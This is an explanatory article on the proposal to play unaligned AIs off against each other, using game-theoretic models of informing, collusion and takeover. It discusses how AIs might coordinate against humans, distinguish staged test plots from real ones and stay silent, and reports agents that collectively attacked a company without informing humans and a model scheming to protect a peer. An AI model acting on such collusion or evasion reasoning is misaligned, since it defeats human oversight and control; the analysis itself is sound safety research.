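# Setting Unaligned AIs Against Each Other to Obtain Useful Technology

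## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Setting unaligned AIs against each other is a proposal from AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. An unaligned AI has different goals from the people who run it, so it serves them only while that suits its own ends. Nobody knows how to build a very capable AI and be confident that it is aligned. Supporters of the proposal accept this and would build several AIs that they do not trust, each with different goals. They would arrange the rewards so that each AI does useful work and is deterred from turning on its makers.

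The goal of the plan is to obtain technology that human engineers could not produce themselves. The worst outcome is takeover, in which the AIs permanently end human control and divide what they gain. Critics expect the plan to fail through collusion, meaning that the AIs cooperate against the humans who set them to compete. They think this is most likely with AIs capable enough to make the plan worthwhile.

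### How it would work

The makers ask each AI for designs or research and also reward it for informing, which means telling humans about another AI's sabotage or plot. In its strongest form, the proposal requires only that no AI can count on the others to keep quiet, even if none of them is trustworthy.

Suppose a government wants a machine that turns seawater into drinking water at a tenth of today's cost, and no human engineer knows how to build one. AI A submits a design. If the machine works and nobody finds sabotage in it, A earns a reward, such as computing time or anything else it values that humans can grant. AI B gets the design and searches it for sabotage, such as a part that fails after ten years or a controller that takes secret orders from A. B earns a reward for every fault that humans can confirm. AI C gets both the design and B's report, and looks for anything that B missed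 or hid. If C finds something, C collects the reward and B loses its own.

Humans only have to check the faults that an AI points out. B could earn rewards by inventing faults, so humans should give a reward only once an engineer can see the fault in the drawings or reproduce it on a test bench. Checking a reported fault is still much easier than finding one. Engineers may be able to confirm that a particular valve is bad even if they could not have found it among a million parts. A's sabotage gets through only if B and C both stay silent about it, and C would be giving up a reward to protect two AIs whose goals it does not share.

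### Why it appeals

Training can go wrong in many ways, so two AIs with goals that humans dislike probably dislike each other's goals too. If so, their makers can use an existing rivalry instead of having to create one. This inference is stronger for AIs trained separately than for copies of a single model, which could share the same wrong goal.

Humans also move first. Before any of the AIs can plan, people decide which ones to switch on, what each may see, which may talk to each other, and what each is rewarded for.

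The proposal also rests on the precedent of human institutions, which the novelist David Brin has emphasized more than most. Brin (2023) lists markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as arenas in which competition has worked, imperfectly but better than any other method, and he wants the same among AIs. In his essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, which gives the popular version of the proposal, he argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so people should get them competing and "tattling or whistle-blowing on each other". An essayist for the Imagining the Digital Future Center compares such AIs to rival lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists.

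Brin agrees with a reader of his blog that such competition needs rules and referees. He also thinks that each AI must have a separate identity, with a name and an address in the real world, because people cannot reward an informer or punish a saboteur if they cannot tell which AI did what.

It is less clear how far this precedent applies to AIs. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post about this hope, points out that the American constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs will have better tools for cooperation than politicians do. The post gives the example of cats, which have done remarkably well at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. Yet people also cooperate to spay cats, through conversations and professional bodies in which no cat can take part. The people whom courts and parliaments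 protect can at least follow what the rival parties are doing, but humans among much cleverer AIs might, like the cats, be unable to.

### Three versions

Disputes about the proposal often go astray because the two sides have different AIs in mind.

In one version of the proposal, people run several rival superintelligences, which are AIs far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Each has broad knowledge and its own plans, and people rely on the rivalry between them for protection. This version could produce the most useful technology, but collusion would also be hardest to stop.

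In a narrow-systems approach, each AI has one kind of task and only the information that task requires. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, is the main advocate. His systems are limited more in range than in depth. One that answers only questions about materials might outperform every living chemist and still have no plans for the world. Bayesian Investor finds this approach more promising than checks and balances among general agents, but considers it reckless to treat it as the default outcome, because developers will be tempted to build AIs that act as general agents.

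*AIs of rival companies.* Several firms build powerful AIs for their own reasons, and the AIs end up competing although nobody designed the contest. The book *Gaming the Future* rests on a similar hope, that a variety of AIs will reproduce constitutional checks and balances. But nobody in this version sets the payoffs, keeps the AIs apart or rewards informers, unless governments and markets happen to do so. The AIs may also reach a balance of power that leaves humans out. Bayesian Investor remarks that a better balance of power among humans does little to help chimpanzees.

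An argument about one version of the proposal may prove nothing about another. Even a proof that superintelligences always collude would not rule out a version that uses narrow systems, and good behavior from a hundred narrow systems would be little evidence of how twenty superintelligences would behave.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and who betrays whom

The hope that AIs will inform on one another usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated than if they betrayed each other. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects in separate rooms.

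B and C from the desalination example can take the suspects' places. Both have spotted A's sabotage, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to tell the humans. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the AI that gets it.

| | C stays silent | C informs |
|---|---|---|
| **B stays silent** | B gets 3, C gets 3 | B gets 0, C gets 5 |
| **B informs** | B gets 5, C gets 0 | B gets 1, C gets 1 |

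If both AIs stay silent, the sabotage succeeds and each takes a share worth 3. If only one informs, it gets the full reward of 5, and humans shut down the other, which gets 0. If both inform, neither has exclusive information to offer, and each gets 1.

If C stays silent, B gets 5 by informing and 3 by staying silent. If C informs, B gets 1 by informing and 0 by staying silent. B should therefore inform in either case, and the same reasoning holds for C. They end up with 1 each, when joint silence would have given them 3 each. This outcome is bad for the suspects in the story, but it is what the humans who set up the contest want.

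The result would be the same for any payoffs that rank informing alone highest, then both staying silent, then both informing, then staying silent alone. But this ranking is an assumption. If a successful plot were worth 6 to each AI, B would do better to stay silent whenever it expected C to stay silent, and the argument for informing would fail.

Game theorists call the betraying move "defecting", but the word causes confusion in this debate. In the table, an AI that defects betrays another AI and helps humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, uses the same game with humans on one side and AIs on the other, so an AI that defects betrays humans. In its models, each side's best strategy by default is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does. Humans would like to escape the dilemma they share with the AIs, but they want the AIs to stay in the one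 they share with each other. The terms "informing" and "collusion" avoid the ambiguity.

### How the dispute developed

The hope is older than today's AI systems. An essayist for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, looked forward to many different minds, far beyond our own, competing under civil rules and holding each other accountable. He traced the idea to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

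Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was an early opponent. He warned that anyone who does not know how to reach a goal safely with one AI should not imagine doing it safely with two or more. Around 2015, in Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the case for this warning before judging it wrong. In his example, two AIs can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief, but if the other AI stops it, that AI gains 1 and the thief loses 2. These payoffs seem to prevent all theft, but the AIs could get around them. Each could promise to stop the other only if the other does the same, or, since they meet every day, they could fall into a habit of letting each other steal. Christiano closed these loopholes but found more, and he did not know whether he had found them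 all.

He was calm about collusion because of how engineers train AI systems. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, changes a system in small steps to reduce its error on the current cases. Under simplifying mathematical assumptions, the system will do almost as well over time as any fixed alternative would have done on the same cases. An AI that let thefts pass in the hope of later favours would do worse than one that stopped them, so training should favour the one that stopped them. On this view, collusion comes from a particular kind of open-ended optimisation that designers need not use. But the guarantee is about what training favours, and the proposal has to deal with AIs that have acquired long-range goals of their own. Such an AI may not behave as the guarantee suggests once it sees a chance to act on those goals.

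In 2019 Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could readily prevent superintelligent question-answering systems from colluding, chiefly by using diverse, competing systems and critics. Yudkowsky argued the opposite in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. According to point 34, humans cannot take part in coordination schemes among superintelligences because they cannot reason reliably about the systems' code. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, Yudkowsky argues, the natural result would be that they cooperate with each other but not with humanity. According to point 35, playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. His example is an AI that secretly wants to maximise paperclips checking designs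 from one that secretly wants to maximise staples.

In point 35, Yudkowsky claims only that AIs above a certain capability threshold would collude in this way. Elsewhere in the list, he objects to weaker AIs on the grounds that nothing an AI could do is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI soon afterwards. Anyone who defends the proposal by limiting it to narrow systems therefore has to show that those systems can do enough to prevent this.

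Drexler restated his case later in 2022 and made its logic explicit. The claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude covers every possible arrangement of them, so one arrangement that prevents collusion would refute it, even if others fail. This seems right as far as it goes, but builders also have to find such an arrangement with the training methods they have, and know that they have found it. Bayesian Investor, writing between Drexler's two pieces, gave his ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to work out something more stable with superintelligent advice, but doubted that typical software developers would accept the burdens unprompted.

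The critics returned to the subject in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They compare the plan to a city of quarrelling sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The children pay anyone who exposes a plot from a chest of treasure, which works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. The monitors are also a problem, because an AI clever enough to see through the tricks of the AIs it watches may be clever enough to betray the humans too. The comparison assumes that the chest will one day be within reach, which defenders of the proposal hope to prevent.

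### What has to be true

The proposal depends on several conditions. They are not fully independent, since AIs with nothing to gain together would have no use for promises to one another. But people can hardly expect any of them to hold perfectly, and so a defender needs them all to hold to a fair degree:

1. Each AI expects to gain more by informing than by staying silent, even when silence might lead to takeover.
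2. The AIs have no common interest against humans strong enough to outweigh those rewards.
3. They cannot come to trust each other by reasoning about each other's code.
4. They cannot strike a bargain that beats anything humans offer, unless humans can join the bargaining themselves.
5. People can select the AIs and keep them apart well enough to prevent collusion.
6. People can check the technology they receive and use it safely.
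7. Real AI systems, when people set them against each other, behave as the argument requires.

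## When an AI gains by informing on the others

Whether an AI gains by informing on the others depends on what it could get from a takeover, how likely the takeover is to succeed, and what it expects the others to do. A small model puts these on one scale, but only to illustrate. Nobody has measured any of its numbers, and the conclusions depend on the ratios between them.

### Twenty AIs and a plot

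Suppose N AIs all know of a plot for a joint takeover. If they all stay silent, the takeover succeeds with probability p. Success is worth V in total, split equally among the AIs. A failed plot is worth nothing, and one informer is enough to make the plot fail. Each informer earns a reward r, which humans deliver with probability q.

An AI that expects all the others to stay silent gets pV/N on average if it stays silent too, and qr if it informs. So it does better by staying silent when pV/N is greater than qr.

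Suppose 20 AIs could attempt a takeover that has an even chance of success and would give them 1,000,000 to split equally. Humans offer a reward of 100 to an AI that informs on the others, and they deliver it nine times in ten. An AI's expected gain is then 0.5 × 1,000,000 / 20 = 25,000 from staying silent and 0.9 × 100 = 90 from informing.

That comparison assumes the AI is sure the others will keep quiet. Suppose instead that each of the other 19 will inform with probability e, independently of the rest. The plot stays secret only if all 19 keep quiet, so silence is worth 25,000 × (1 − e)¹⁹.

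| Chance that each other AI informs (e) | Chance that all 19 stay silent | Value of silence | Value of informing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25,000 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | about 3,380 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | about 360 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | about 106 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | about 28 | 90 |

Informing and staying silent are equally good for an AI when e is about 0.26. Modest doubts about each AI multiply into a large doubt about the group, which helps the humans. But an AI at the break-even point is 99.6% sure that somebody will expose the plot. With these payoffs, an AI gains so much if the plot succeeds, and loses so little if it fails, that it would stay silent even if it thought the others were very unlikely to do the same.

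### An assurance game

An AI's better choice here depends on what the others do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma informing is always better. Staying silent gets an AI 25,000 if the other 19 also stay silent and nothing if they all inform, while informing gets it 90 in either case. So there are two stable outcomes. Either all the AIs stay silent or they all inform, and no AI can gain by switching alone. This is an assurance game, in which a player's best choice is to cooperate if the others do and back out if they do not.

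In a prisoner's dilemma, the humans can rely on the payoffs alone, but in an assurance game with these numbers they also need the AIs to distrust each other. Every AI would prefer that they all stay silent, so the outcome depends largely on how the AIs could come to trust each other to do so, for instance by examining each other's code.

People on both sides tend to describe the set-up as if the payoffs alone determined the outcome. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a critic's post, presents the proposal as a way to give AIs an incentive to betray each other. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, say that immunity for the first AI to report a conspiracy creates a prisoner's dilemma among the conspirators. Immunity can create that dilemma only if the reward for reporting is big enough.

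In the model, when all the other AIs stay silent, an AI gains by informing only if 0.9r exceeds 25,000, so the reward r must be above about 27,800. That is 278 times the reward assumed so far and almost 3% of the total gain from a takeover.

The outcome also depends on how many informers the humans pay. If they promise 27,800 to every informer, all 20 AIs can inform and be slightly better off than if they had plotted together. The AIs then face no dilemma, but the humans owe about 556,000, more than half the value of the takeover. If the humans promise the same sum only to the first informer, an AI still does better by informing when the others are silent. If all 20 race to inform, each has a one-in-twenty chance of the prize, and that chance is worth about 1,250. This is more than the nothing an AI would get by staying silent while others inform, but far less than the 25,000 each could have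 had from joint silence. Paying only the first informer therefore makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and it costs the humans a twentieth as much.

### What human cartels teach about the size of the reward

Competition authorities use the same method against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. Idowu and colleagues describe the European truck cartel, for which the European Commission fined a group of manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN, which revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros. Other members that cooperated got smaller reductions in their fines, depending on when they came forward and how much they helped. Idowu and colleagues want to reward AIs in the same way, giving less for later or less complete disclosures.

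MAN's reward was being spared a fine of 1.2 billion euros, so nobody had to fund it. A large reward can also be promised but never paid. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing programs. The first program to abandon a collusive price is guaranteed a top-up to its revenue if the others retaliate by cutting their own prices. Since each program gains by being first, they all return to competitive prices at once, and the guarantee costs nothing.

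*Proof of Diligence* (2024) applies the same method to watchtowers, programs that check the work of a blockchain system. The watchtowers might agree to skip the checking. The system pays any watchtower that exposes such an agreement enough to cover what it loses by leaving. The only stable outcome is then for every watchtower to do its own checking.

The figure of 27,800 comes from the rule about covering the informer's losses. Humans can afford to follow that rule for watchtowers because a lazy watchtower saves only the cost of some computing. But a takeover would give the AIs far more than any cartel gains, and possibly more than the humans own.

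Large rewards also make false accusations more profitable. If humans wrongly accept one invented report in a hundred, a false accusation is worth about 250 when r is 27,800, nearly three times what a true one earned when r was 100. Idowu and colleagues expect capable AIs to try to falsely accuse their competitors. They also warn that AIs might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, so the reward should be high enough to break up collusion but not so high that informing becomes the most profitable activity. If the AIs are plotting a takeover, there may be no reward that meets both requirements, because one large enough to compete with a share of the world would probably exceed anything an AI could earn by honest engineering.

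### If rewards were free

The most optimistic result about such rewards comes from economic theory. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who does not know what the AIs want or what they can do, and asks each AI to report both. The designer cannot check the reports against the truth, but can compare them with each other.

What an AI privately knows shapes what it expects the others to report. The designer knows how knowledge and expectations are related, and scores each AI by how well the expectations implied by its own report match what the others reported. The designer then adjusts the AI's reward to cancel whatever it would privately have gained or lost from the desired action, and attaches an unlimited penalty to any other action. If AIs that differ in what they know or want also differ in what they expect of the others, honesty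 and obedience are a stable outcome, and the designer can obtain any behavior the AIs are capable of.

The proof shows how large the rewards must be. An AI that lies loses some of its reward but may gain something elsewhere, so the designer must scale up the rewards until the loss is greater than the gain. If the gain from lying is a share of a takeover, the rewards have to grow with the value of the takeover. Bergemann and colleagues can allow for this because they assume that rewards use no resources and have no upper limit. That is reasonable for the numbers a training program assigns to an AI's outputs, since the program can double a number without using more resources. It is much less reasonable for an AI that has come to want computing time or raw materials, and even an unlimited penalty does little to deter an AI that expects to escape it.

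Honesty is also not the only stable outcome. In an example with two AIs, a fair coin decides whether both see a "high" signal or one sees "high" and the other sees "low". Each scores 2/3 on average if both report truthfully, but 7/9 if both always report "high", so they gain by lying together. That agreement is unstable, because either AI could then switch to "low" and score 1. But if one AI always reports "high" and the other always reports "low", neither can do better by switching alone, and the designer learns nothing from their reports. Bergemann and colleagues leave for later work the harder problem of designing rewards that rule out every bad outcome, which is the problem that matters when unaligned AIs are looking for a way to collude.

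### What moves the break-even point

**The number of AIs.** In a larger group, each AI gets a smaller share and there are more possible informers. With 100 AIs and the other numbers unchanged, universal silence is worth 5,000 to each, and a reward of about 5,600 is enough to end it. At the earlier reward of 100, the break-even point falls from 0.26 to about 0.04. With only two AIs, like B and C in the desalination example, each gains by informing only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will inform.

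But these gains depend on the AIs deciding independently. If the other 19 reason alike, so that either all inform or none does, silence is worth 25,000 × (1 − e), and informing is the better choice only when e is above 99.6%. Twenty copies of one model may be closer to this case than to independence. A bigger group could also be better at taking over, which would raise p and undo part of the benefit.

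**Goals that modest resources satisfy.** So far, each AI has valued a million units a million times as much as one. Suppose instead that an AI wants 1,000 units and has no use for more. Its share of a successful takeover would be 50,000 units, but it would value that share no more than 1,000 units, and an even chance of getting it is worth 500. A reward of about 560 is now enough to make the AI inform when all the others stay silent, compared with 27,800 under the earlier assumption.

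An AI can want ever more resources and still prefer a safe gain to a gamble. For example, if an AI starts with 100 units and values every doubling of its resources equally, a reward of about 3,100 units is enough to make informing worthwhile.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies try to train this kind of caution into their systems. It considers a single AI with a 50% chance of taking over. If the AI's satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, humans have to offer it more than half the universe before it prefers to cooperate. The split among twenty AIs lowers the required offer to a fortieth of the prize, which is one of the better arguments for using twenty. Caution would lower it further. But the proposal assumes that people cannot reliably give AIs the goals they intend, and training would have to instill caution too. Caution may be easier to instill than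 full alignment, since it leaves open what the AI wants the resources for. Still, an AI that only appeared cautious would be dangerous because its makers would have set its reward low.

**The penalty for a failed plot.** So far, the model has assumed no penalty for a failed plot. Suppose instead that every AI that stayed silent loses 1,000 if the plot fails, whether because somebody informed or because the attempt itself went wrong. The break-even point then drops from 0.26 to about 0.15. With a penalty of 10,000, it drops below 0.06. Penalties therefore have a much larger effect on AIs that already have some doubt about each other than on AIs that have none. With r still at 100, a penalty has to reach almost 50,000, as much as an AI's whole share of a successful takeover, before it breaks universal silence.

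Humans may not be able to impose losses of that size. Shutting an AI down deprives it only of what it would have had by staying in service, so an AI that expects its makers to replace it next month has little to lose. Idowu and colleagues add that developers can copy, reset or retrain an AI cheaply, so a threatened sanction may have no lasting target.

**Doubt about whether the plot is real.** Humans can invent plots and see who reports them. An AI that suspects this should value the takeover less, but suspicion alone is rarely enough to make it inform. If it thinks a test and a real plot are equally likely, silence is still worth 12,500, compared with 90 for informing. Suspicion has much more effect when humans also punish AIs that fail the test. With a penalty of 10,000, even an AI that fully trusts the other 19 will inform once it thinks a test is about two-thirds likely.

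Bergemann and colleagues think designers could use this uncertainty to discipline AIs, but note that what an AI believes depends on how realistic the tests are. Realistic tests become harder to make as AIs improve, because a fake plot has to look like a real opportunity to an AI that may understand computer security better than the people who staged it. An AI that can tell the difference will report every fake plot and stay silent about the real one, so its excellent test record would give its makers no protection.

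### Whether the incentive lasts

The scheme doesn't need these refinements while the AIs are weak. If a takeover has a one in a thousand chance of success, silence is worth 50 and informing is worth 90, so an AI should inform even if it is certain that nobody else will. With a reward of 100, informing remains the better choice as long as the takeover's chance of success, p, is below 0.0018.

*Making deals with early schemers* considers paying AIs to reveal that they are unaligned. An AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, so the plan is aimed at "early schemers", which conspire against humans without a reasonable chance of success and may have no better option than to accept. The AI must have some basic trust in the humans and want things they can provide fairly cheaply. The plan does not strictly require an AI that values additional resources less as it gets more of them,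 because an AI with very little chance of winning will give up that chance for a small payment.

The model represents this trust as q. If q halves, it takes twice the reward to get an AI to inform when all the others stay silent. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that humans can verifiably complete in the near term over promises about the distant future.

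Critics argue that this stage will end. In the city of sociopaths from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, it ends when the sociopaths can take the chest from which the children pay informers. In the model's terms, p has risen. The reward is also no longer an alternative to the takeover, because whoever wins the takeover gets the chest too. Humans who are about to lose control cannot solve this by promising more, since an AI has no reason to inform in exchange for something it is about to take anyway.

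The critics also argue that the task itself can give the AIs a reason to collude. Suppose humans are using them to solve alignment, so that they can build a superintelligence that shares human goals. Once it exists, the unaligned AIs that helped to build it will never have another chance at the resources of the universe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to children who offer the sociopaths a pittance for help with a ritual that will make the children rulers forever, a far bigger request than asking for candy. The critics expect the pressure to be greatest when the ritual looks nearly complete, and expect the sociopaths to search especially hard then for ways to collude.

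An AI has more reason to inform early than before the last task, because an early informer keeps its place and may get another opportunity later. Suppose we add to the model a one in ten chance of a later 50,000 share. Informing is then worth 5,090 in all, and an AI should inform if it thinks each of the others is at least 8% likely to do so. Before the last task, no later opportunity remains, so informing is worth 90 again and the break-even point goes back up to 26%. The AIs are then much more willing to stay silent, even though the humans have changed neither the reward nor the tests.

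Idowu and colleagues point out, however, that conspirators may learn to identify informers and exclude them from profitable cooperation afterwards, and that this fear matters most when the AIs expect to deal with each other for a long time. Before the last task, the conspirators have little time left to punish an informer. An AI that informs then gives up its last chance at takeover, but it need not worry about revenge if the plot collapses. Which effect is larger depends on whether the AI had been guided until then by fear of the other AIs or by hope of a later takeover.

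The argument also depends on what humans ask for. A better way to make drinking water would not end the AIs' prospects, so asking for one creates pressure closer to that of asking for candy. Defenders could try to request only such tasks, or offer much more than a pittance for the last task. They would still have to deal with the rise in p, because p rises as the AIs become more capable, whatever the task.

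### One truthful AI among twenty

In an online discussion of Drexler's 2022 proposal, Yudkowsky returned to his example of twenty superintelligences and saw a certain hubris in expecting to make them betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating. A commenter replied that a superintelligence caught in an outright deception would die, because people would stop using a model they could not trust. So if one of the twenty told the truth, all those that lied would die. The commenter added that many of the twenty may never have communicated with each other.

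This is an assurance game with a heavy penalty, not a prisoner's dilemma as the commenter called it, but it is still a serious problem for the plotters. With a penalty of 10,000, an AI should inform as soon as it thinks each of the others is about 6% likely to inform. Complete strangers could easily doubt each other that much. The humans also do not need most of the AIs to be truthful, or even to know in advance which one will be.

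This works only if one report is enough to stop a plot, so the humans must understand the report, believe it and still be able to act on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks what people would do after catching an AI cheating, which matters here because a plot might survive exposure. If it has one chance in ten of surviving, an AI that knows another will inform can still expect about 2,500 from staying silent, before any penalty, because one truthful AI no longer guarantees that the plot fails.

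The reply also works only if the AIs decide separately, and a recent case suggests they may not. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated. According to *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a forum post about their report, the investigation covered more than a thousand agents, which unanimously decided against informing a human. If each of a thousand agents independently had even a 1% chance of informing, the chance that none would do so would be less than one in 20,000.

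Most of those agents ran on the same internal model, so their silence is weak evidence about AIs trained separately and given different goals. If nobody had promised them anything for informing, their silence is even weaker evidence about whether rewards would lead AIs to inform. But it counts against the idea that a large enough group will always contain an informer.

AIs might also stay silent for reasons other than a share of the winnings. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash weighed giving an accurate score against protecting its partner. In the model, an AI that valued protecting a peer at more than 90 would refuse the reward even if the plot had no chance of success. The reply to Yudkowsky assumes that AIs are self-interested and have no such attachments.

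Yudkowsky's argument also depends on assumptions. A takeover must have a fair chance of success and be worth far more to the AIs than anything humans can offer. Each AI must also have good reason to think the others will stay silent. All twenty would be better off if they all stayed silent, but that isn't reason enough, because players in an assurance game can agree on the best outcome and still end up in a worse one. Yudkowsky answers that AIs able to model each other's thinking will know what the others will do.

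## Whether AIs with different goals share an interest against humans

Being able to predict the other AIs helps an AI plotting against humans only if they would all gain from working together. The model of twenty AIs assumed they would, since it split the gains from a takeover equally. Commenters on Drexler's 2022 post argued at length about whether AIs with different goals would see each other as partners.

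One commenter thought unaligned AIs would be mortal rivals, because power helps with almost any far-reaching, long-term goal, and two AIs that want to rebuild the universe in different ways must eventually fight. On this view, unaligned AIs have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, and an alliance between them lasts only until one can overpower the other. Yudkowsky replied that AIs can gain from cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites, or something equally exotic. Another participant, TekhneMakre, explained the reasoning in several replies, which Yudkowsky endorsed.

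### Rivals with something to gain together

In a strictly competitive game, whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. Two AIs can have incompatible goals without being in such a game. The table gives example payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| Outcome | Each AI wants only to own the universe | The AIs' goals are exact opposites |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
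| B gets the universe | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Humans shut both down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The AIs win and flip a coin for the universe | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the middle column, both AIs prefer the coin flip to being shut down. This holds even if the coin is unfair, because an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up with the universe is still better off than one that humans are certain to shut down.

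In the right-hand column, the coin flip is worth exactly as much as being shut down. A biased coin doesn't help, because it lowers B's expected payoff by as much as it raises A's. No deal can make both better off, so neither has a reason to join a plot.

The commenter objected that an AI that wants only to own the universe does not care whether a rival owns it or nobody does. That is true, but this indifference also lets the two AIs make a deal, because the one that loses the coin flip is no worse off than if humans had shut it down. The payoffs add up to 1 if either AI wins and to 0 if neither does, and no rescaling can make those totals equal.

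The commenter accepted the arithmetic but thought the third outcome was too unlikely to matter, since somebody always wins in the long run. If only the first two outcomes are possible, the game is strictly competitive. But the commenter was imagining AIs so far ahead that humans could no longer turn them off. The proposal relies on humans being able to shut the AIs down, but that power also gives the AIs a common interest against humans. If humans lost that power, the AIs might well fight each other, but humans would have little influence over who won.

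TekhneMakre gave two more reasons why rivals can gain from a deal. War uses up resources that the two sides could have shared, though the commenter thought the losses from a fight over Earth would be trivial compared with a galaxy. An AI may also value half the universe at more than half the value of the whole. If it values a share at the square root of its size, a guaranteed half is worth about 0.71 of the whole, while a coin flip for everything is worth 0.5. Two such AIs would rather divide the universe than fight for it.

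The prospect of a later war still affects some AIs. In the earlier model, an AI with a use for only 1,000 units valued universal silence at 500. If the twenty AIs instead fight until one owns everything, and each is equally likely to win, silence is worth only 25 to that AI, so the original reward of 100 is enough to make it inform. An AI that values every unit equally is unaffected, because a one-in-twenty chance of getting everything is worth as much to it as a twentieth of the total.

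Drexler rejected both sides' assumption that the AIs would have ambitions for the universe. His narrow systems would have none, and so would have nothing to divide or fight over. A defender who relies on this has to know that training has actually produced such systems.

### Goals that are exact opposites

If AIs that are ordinary rivals could still make a deal, people could try to make them more strongly opposed. One participant asked why assigning some AIs to attack the others' work would not make them antagonistic enough to prevent a deal. Yudkowsky conceded that if someone could make exactly two AIs with exactly opposite goals, at least one might have an incentive to betray the other.

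The commenter replied that a goal is easy to invert, because anyone who can build an AI that maximizes paperclips can build one that minimizes them. The commenter did not think this made the plan useful. If a goal is written as a formula, adding a minus sign inverts it. But Yudkowsky objected that nobody writes the goals of present systems. Gradient descent produces enormous arrays of numbers, and people cannot read a goal out of them or put a chosen one in. Developers can reverse the reward they use in training, but the AI may come to want something other than the reward. If rewarding paperclips produces an AI that wants shiny objects, penalizing paperclips will not necessarily produce one that hates shiny objects.

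The AIs' goals may not need to be exact opposites, though. Suppose each AI values its rival's victory at −0.99 instead of −1. The coin flip is then worth 0.005 to each, a hundredth of what it was worth to AIs that wanted only to own the universe, so humans could make a better offer with a reward a hundredth as large. Near-opposites would therefore work almost as well as exact opposites. But their makers would have to know that the goals were nearly opposite in every respect that mattered, which requires much of the same mastery as making exact opposites.

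The method also doesn't extend beyond two AIs. If B's goal is the exact opposite of A's, and C's is the exact opposite of B's, then A and C want the same thing. A group of twenty could therefore contain at most two camps, and AIs in the same camp would have no conflict of interest.

The AI critics and auditors that Drexler proposes need a weaker kind of opposition. Rewarding AIs for finding sabotage, as in the desalination example, makes them compete if they care only about their scores on the task. But an AI with goals for the wider universe could accept a bad score in return for a share of what the AIs would gain by cooperating against humans.

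Yudkowsky called the creation of exact opposites dangerous ground without explaining why. One danger is that A's goal might include some concern for human welfare, in which case its exact opposite would want people to suffer. That would be worse than an AI that is merely indifferent to them. Another danger is that whichever AI was losing would have a reason to destroy what they were competing for, including the Earth. An AI with a 40% chance of beating its opposite expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from the contest, so it would rather see everything destroyed, which is worth 0.

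### What humans add to a coalition

The commenter also asked why people assume that AIs would ally against humans. To an AI, humans are one more party with different goals. An AI should therefore be as likely to ally with humans against another AI as with that AI against humans, unless humans and AIs differ in some other way.

Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups form and divide what they win, can make this question precise. In this model, the players are two AIs, A and B, and humans. The prize is worth 1, and their shares of it are *a*, *b* and *h*, respectively. A division is stable if no group of players could leave and win more for its members than they already get.

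Suppose first that any two players can beat the third. Each pair must then receive at least the whole prize, or it would do better to break away:

- *a* + *b* ≥ 1
- *a* + *h* ≥ 1
- *b* + *h* ≥ 1

Adding these conditions counts every share twice, so 2(*a* + *b* + *h*) ≥ 3, which means the shares must total at least 1.5. The prize is only 1, so no division is stable. If A and B agree to take half each, humans can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A, left with nothing, can then offer the humans 0.5, which beats their 0.4, and B then has to make a better offer.

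Now suppose that only A and B together can win. They must receive at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for humans. Any split between the two AIs is stable, because humans can offer neither of them anything better.

Supporters of the proposal would like to arrange the third case, in which either AI can win with human help but the two AIs cannot win together without it. If B held 0.1 of the prize, humans and A could drop B and divide that 0.1 between them. Humans and B could do the same with any share held by A, so the only stable division gives humans the whole prize.

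| Who can win | Stable divisions |
|---|---|
| Humans with either AI, but not the two AIs alone | Humans get everything |
| Any two of the three | None |
| Only the two AIs together | Humans get nothing |

The dispute therefore depends on how much humans add to a coalition. A modest contribution may not be enough to break up an alliance between the AIs. Suppose that A and B together can win the whole prize, while humans with one AI could secure only a part of it, *w*. If *w* is at most 0.5, an even split between the AIs is stable, since neither would gain by joining the humans instead. The alliance becomes unstable only when *w* exceeds 0.5, which requires one AI with human help to be at least as strong as the other AI alone.

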